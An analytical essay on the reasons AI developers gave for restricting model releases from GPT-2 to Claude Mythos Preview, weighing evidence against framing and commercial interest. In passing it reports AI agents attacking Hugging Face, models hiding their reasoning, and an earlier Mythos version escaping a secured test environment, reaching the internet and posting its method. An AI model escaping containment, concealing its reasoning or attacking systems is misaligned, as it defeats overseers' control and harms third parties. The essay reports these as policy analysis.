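| Spam and disinformation | February 2019 | February 2019: GPT-2 | May 2019: raters trusted Grover's propaganda more than the human originals | November 2019: no strong evidence that anyone had misused GPT-2 |
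| Biased or abusive text | February 2019 | February 2019: GPT-2, in part | 2020: OpenAI acknowledged bias in GPT-3's text | 2024: researchers found covert racism in language models |
| Racing between developers | 2017 | March 2023: OpenAI had delayed GPT-4, in part for this reason | None | None |
| Biological weapons | June 2023 | May 2025: safeguards on Claude Opus 4 | 2025: people with Claude wrote better plans | February 2026: no significant gain in the laboratory |
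| Hacking | 2023 | February 2026: GPT-5.3-Codex, as a precaution | 2024: OpenAI reported state-backed hackers using its models | April 2026: Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack |
| Use by foreign powers | January 2025 | January 2025: export rule on weights, soon rescinded | 2024: the same hackers | June 2026: a Chinese model could find the flaws at issue |
| A model's own conduct | 2023 | September 2026: GPT-6.1 Astra | July 2026: OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face | November 2026: staff reported models that hid their reasoning |

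The table has no row for the argument that restricting release is practice for later models, because that argument does not depend on what the current model can do. It has persisted without evidence of harm. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) still recommends that developers offer hosted access first and publish weights only if no substantial harm emerges over a sufficient period.

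Concerns about disinformation, biased text and racing led to restrictions before there was direct evidence for them. For hacking, foreign use and models' own conduct, the evidence came first, and for biological weapons, the evidence and the restrictions came at about the same time. Up to 2023, developers acted mainly on forecasts. From 2025, they usually had a test result or an incident as evidence.

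But most of the reasons for restricting release are older than the evidence for them. Researchers warned about models' own conduct three years before the attack on Hugging Face, although tests at the time had found GPT-4 bad at surviving by itself. New evidence therefore doesn't explain why these dangers were first given as reasons for restriction, but it better explains when developers started to act on them.

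Evidence against the stated risks has had mixed effects. OpenAI published GPT-2 in full after finding little misuse, as one would expect if evidence mattered. In 2025 it also removed persuasion from the risks its safety framework tracks, but this is harder to interpret because a shorter list also leaves fewer obstacles to a launch. Two trials in January 2024 found that language models gave little or no help with biological weapons, but companies kept citing the risk as a reason for restriction and pointed to future models. Their response is consistent with either framing or a sincere forecast, and the written-plan trials of 2025 gave the forecast some support.

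Of the reasons for restricting release, bias has the history that is hardest to explain by new evidence. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2020) quotes OpenAI's original reason for withholding GPT-2, which included "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale". Evidence of bias in AI systems has since accumulated, but bias has almost disappeared from companies' own rules. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, reports that most companies' frameworks have no threshold for discrimination. NVIDIA and Cohere are exceptions.

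Dropping bias as a reason for restricting release could be a change in framing, and it suits companies that would rather not delay a product for treating some users worse. But a developer could take the evidence seriously and still drop bias as a reason, because limiting access does little to correct it.

Developers also copied one another. *BloombergGPT* (2023) describes a language model for finance that Bloomberg trained partly on news and press releases. Its developers feared that people would use it to imitate such documents, and decided to "follow the practice of other LLM developers in not releasing our model". A developer can follow this practice without running any new tests. Bloomberg also sells financial information, so keeping the model private may have suited its business.

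### Exchanging GPT-2 and Mythos Preview

Suppose that GPT-2 had appeared in 2026 and Claude Mythos Preview in 2019, each with the abilities it really had.

The case for withholding GPT-2 would no longer hold, because anyone can now download a far better text generator. Readers have also changed, since by 2026 most knew that machines could write. In 2019 The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* compared fake text to edited photographs, which would have been very effective propaganda a century ago but fool fewer people now that Photoshop is well known.

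If Mythos Preview had existed in 2019, restricting it would still have been justified, and the case would have been stronger. In 2026 public models could already find many software flaws, and rivals were perhaps months behind. In 2019 its developer would have been about seven years ahead, assuming rivals kept to their actual pace. Maintainers of open-source software could then have dealt with the estimated 3,900 serious flaws at about 11 a week, instead of the 130 to 220 a week needed in 2026. An order to keep the model from foreigners would also have been easier to defend in 2019, because no Chinese company had anything similar.

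Both verdicts depend on what the model can do and what other models can already do, and a change of wording would alter neither. This suggests that new evidence, rather than new framing, explains why the 2026 restriction was better justified than the 2019 one.

However, a developer with Mythos Preview in 2019 might not have discovered until later that the model was good at breaking into computers. OpenAI and its partners looked for harms from GPT-2's text. If OpenAI had examined Mythos Preview in the same way, it would have found that the model was excellent at writing fake news.

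### The same evidence before a different audience

In February 2019, machine-learning researchers and people in AI policy reacted differently to much the same evidence about GPT-2. According to CSET, many of the researchers thought OpenAI was seeking attention and damaging openness, while people in AI policy were largely positive. The policy group welcomed an effort to build publication norms even if GPT-2 was not especially risky.

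Researchers cared whether the model was new and whether they could study it. Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning researcher, found it remarkable only for "how *unremarkable* the technology is", as IEEE Spectrum reported. Anima Anandkumar, a Caltech professor who also directed research at Nvidia, called OpenAI's decision to restrict the model's release "Malicious BS", according to a Verge article reproduced by The Lowdown Blog (2019). She said such secrecy put academics at a big disadvantage.

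Legislators can do little about a text-prediction score, but they already have laws and committees for weapons, crime and foreign threats. One would therefore expect the reasons for restricting release to shift towards national security as the debate moved from research conferences to governments, even if nobody ran a new test. The executive order of October 2023 fits this explanation well, since it defined dangerous models by security threats before the table's first direct evidence for any of them.

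*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that policymakers' interest in existential risk has grown beyond what the arguments for that risk justify. Its examples of this interest include a British summit in 2023 and SB 1047, a bill that California's legislature passed. The paper is about philosophical arguments that AI agents would seek power, and it appeared a month before the attack on Hugging Face.

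Legislators don't always emphasize the largest danger. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a committee of Britain's House of Lords called fears for human existence exaggerated. The committee listed cyberattacks, child sexual exploitation, terrorist content and disinformation as near-term security risks, and considered catastrophe less likely but possible. Extinction isn't the obvious choice for alarming the public either. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for campaign and policy groups, found that messages about existential risk had not produced sustained public engagement, and that concern rose more when people heard about jobs, relationships and mental health.

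### What studies of the debate have measured

No published study appears to have categorized the reasons given for release decisions and compared them with the evidence available at the time. A proper study would have to include models that developers released without restriction, and would still have only a few dozen important cases. Existing studies instead count words and topics in company posts, news and research papers.

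The closest study is Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo's *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), which analysed 424 articles that OpenAI published on its website between December 2015 and July 2025.

| Mentions in OpenAI's web articles | 2019 | 2021 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Safe" and related words | 121 | 24 | 384 | 687 |
| "Risk" | 19 | 12 | 203 | 386 |
| "Ethics" and related words | 2 | 2 | 1 | 7 |

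These are totals, so they would rise if OpenAI published more. The counts also combine different meanings of the same word. "Policy" appeared 143 times in 2017, mostly as a technical term in reinforcement learning, and some mentions of safety in 2019 concerned Safety Gym, a set of test environments unrelated to GPT-2's release. Wilfley and colleagues did find that OpenAI first filed a 2023 post about its plans for AGI under "Safety & Alignment" and later under "Safety" alone. They accuse the company of ethics-washing, or using ethical language to help its reputation, but word counts cannot show why OpenAI chose its words.

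News coverage of AI changed sharply when ChatGPT appeared. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, collected 5,846 articles from 18 popular English-language sites, covering six months on either side of the launch in November 2022. The monthly average rose from 132 articles to 842, and the share of warning language rose to as much as three times its earlier level. Two people read 400 sentences with danger-related language, half from each period. They judged AI to be the source of the danger in about a third of the earlier sentences and two-thirds of the later ones.

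Concern about fraud and abuse drove much of this change, and ChatGPT made fluent text easier to produce. But the share of sentences about vague or unspecified threats also rose, from 13 to 28 per cent by one reader's count. OpenAI had been selling access to GPT-3 since 2020, so part of the alarm came from people encountering an existing technology for the first time.

News coverage of AI's harms, however, mentioned risks to society far more often than extinction. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examines 16,312 English-language articles from 27 countries that reported negative effects of AI between January 2022 and October 2024. About 7 per cent mentioned existential risks, while 51 per cent mentioned risks to society, such as lost jobs and political manipulation. Deception and manipulation alone appeared in 18.5 per cent. The language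 model used to sort the risks put about 15 per cent of a test sample into plainly wrong categories, so these figures are approximate. Still, the articles mentioned deception and manipulation more than twice as often as existential risks. Press attention is therefore a poor explanation for why developers and the US government were building their rules around weapons and loss of control in this period.

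Research did shift towards the new reasons for restricting release. Silva used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences, and found that safety research grew from about 35 papers (0.5 per cent) in 2020 to about 1,300 (6.4 per cent) in 2025, overtaking research on ethics. Only 11 per cent of safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78 per cent of ethics papers. This gap is partly a result of the method, because Silva put each paper in a single category and defined ethics as the study of harms such as discrimination.

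Open disagreement between AI ethics and AI safety is rare in print. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) reports that 5.5 per cent of ethics papers that refer to AI safety reject its framing outright, compared with 0.9 per cent of safety papers that refer to ethics.

Only experiments can show whether a framing changes what people believe. Hoes and Gilardi ran such experiments in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 3,000 people split evenly between Britain and the United States in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups would read about different subjects in the same style.

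In the February experiment, people who read about catastrophe also rated AI's capacity for present harm 0.18 points out of five higher, whereas distraction would have lowered the rating. The only result that supported distraction, from May, fell just short of statistical significance once Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they had tested.

### The charge that danger is publicity

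In 2019 François Chollet, creator of the widely used AI software Keras, called OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 a fear-mongering publicity stunt, according to VentureBeat. Howard reported two common complaints from academics, that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had no reason to withhold it except to generate media hype.

Critics made both complaints again about Mythos Preview. In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, Newport wrote that some early independent tests suggested that the model resembled a version of Claude Opus 4.6 tuned to do better on a handful of benchmarks. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Marcus pointed out that Anthropic's valuation jumped after the warning, and that two months later the company added some guardrails and sold the model to anyone who would pay.

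Outside confirmation is the best test of whether a model is dangerous. There was little for GPT-2, but software maintainers and the AI Security Institute both provided some for Mythos Preview, which is hard to reconcile with Newport's reading. However, confirmation of the danger is weak evidence of the developer's motive for restricting release.

The revenue a company gives up seems a better test of its motive, because forgoing sales makes caution expensive. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), researchers most often cited financial pressure as the reason companies would release even models that could automate AI research. OpenAI was not yet selling its models in 2019, so it lost little revenue by withholding GPT-2. Anthropic gave up more revenue in 2026, though it may have lacked the computers to serve everyone anyway.

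A company can also profit from a warning about its product. Suppose a company worth $500 billion delays a product for two months and loses $1 billion a month in sales. If the attention raises the company's value by 1 per cent, its owners gain $5 billion and lose $2 billion. Lost sales are convincing evidence of sincerity only if the announcement brings in less than the delay costs. Marcus's point about the valuation is therefore relevant, but a model that really could find thousands of flaws would also have impressed investors.

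Who gets access first is another clue. In 2019 the researcher Matt Gardner complained that OpenAI had shown the large model to journalists but not to any researchers he knew of, under an embargo that put all the stories out on one day (quoted in The Next Web). That looks like a publicity campaign, even if OpenAI also wanted a public discussion. Anthropic gave its model to companies that could repair software, as one would expect if it believed its own warning, though those companies were also potential customers.

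It also matters whether a company said beforehand what would make release acceptable. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would test new safeguards on a less dangerous Opus model before making models like Mythos widely available, as The Decoder reported. The June release of a version with safeguards was therefore not the reversal that Marcus described. But it came soon after Anthropic said in late May that no company had strong enough safeguards for such a release.

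### How framing steers the search for evidence

Evidence, framing and interest can all contribute to one decision. When Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, it had thousands of confirmed or suspected flaws as evidence. It was probably also short of computing power, which would have given it an interest in limiting access. According to The Decoder, the company's report on the model described an earlier version that escaped from a secured test environment, reached the internet and posted details of its method on public websites. Anthropic could have justified the restriction by the risk of losing control of the model, but it cited the risk of hacking instead. It had some reason to do so, because the final version misbehaved less often than earlier models.

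The choice of heading affects what people test next. Silva argues that companies' frameworks determine which tests researchers build, and that those tests then influence which work gets funded and published. Suppose that two dangers are equally real, and that each test for either one has a 20 per cent chance of finding it. If researchers run twenty tests for the danger named in the frameworks and two for the other, they have a 99 per cent chance of finding the first and a 36 per cent chance of finding the second. The published evidence will then seem to justify the original choice of heading. Self-interest can have the same effect if companies prefer to look for problems they know how to fix.

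The way a risk is framed does not determine what studies of it find. By 2024 biological weapons were among the most prominent reasons for restricting release, yet RAND and OpenAI both published trials that gave this reason little support.
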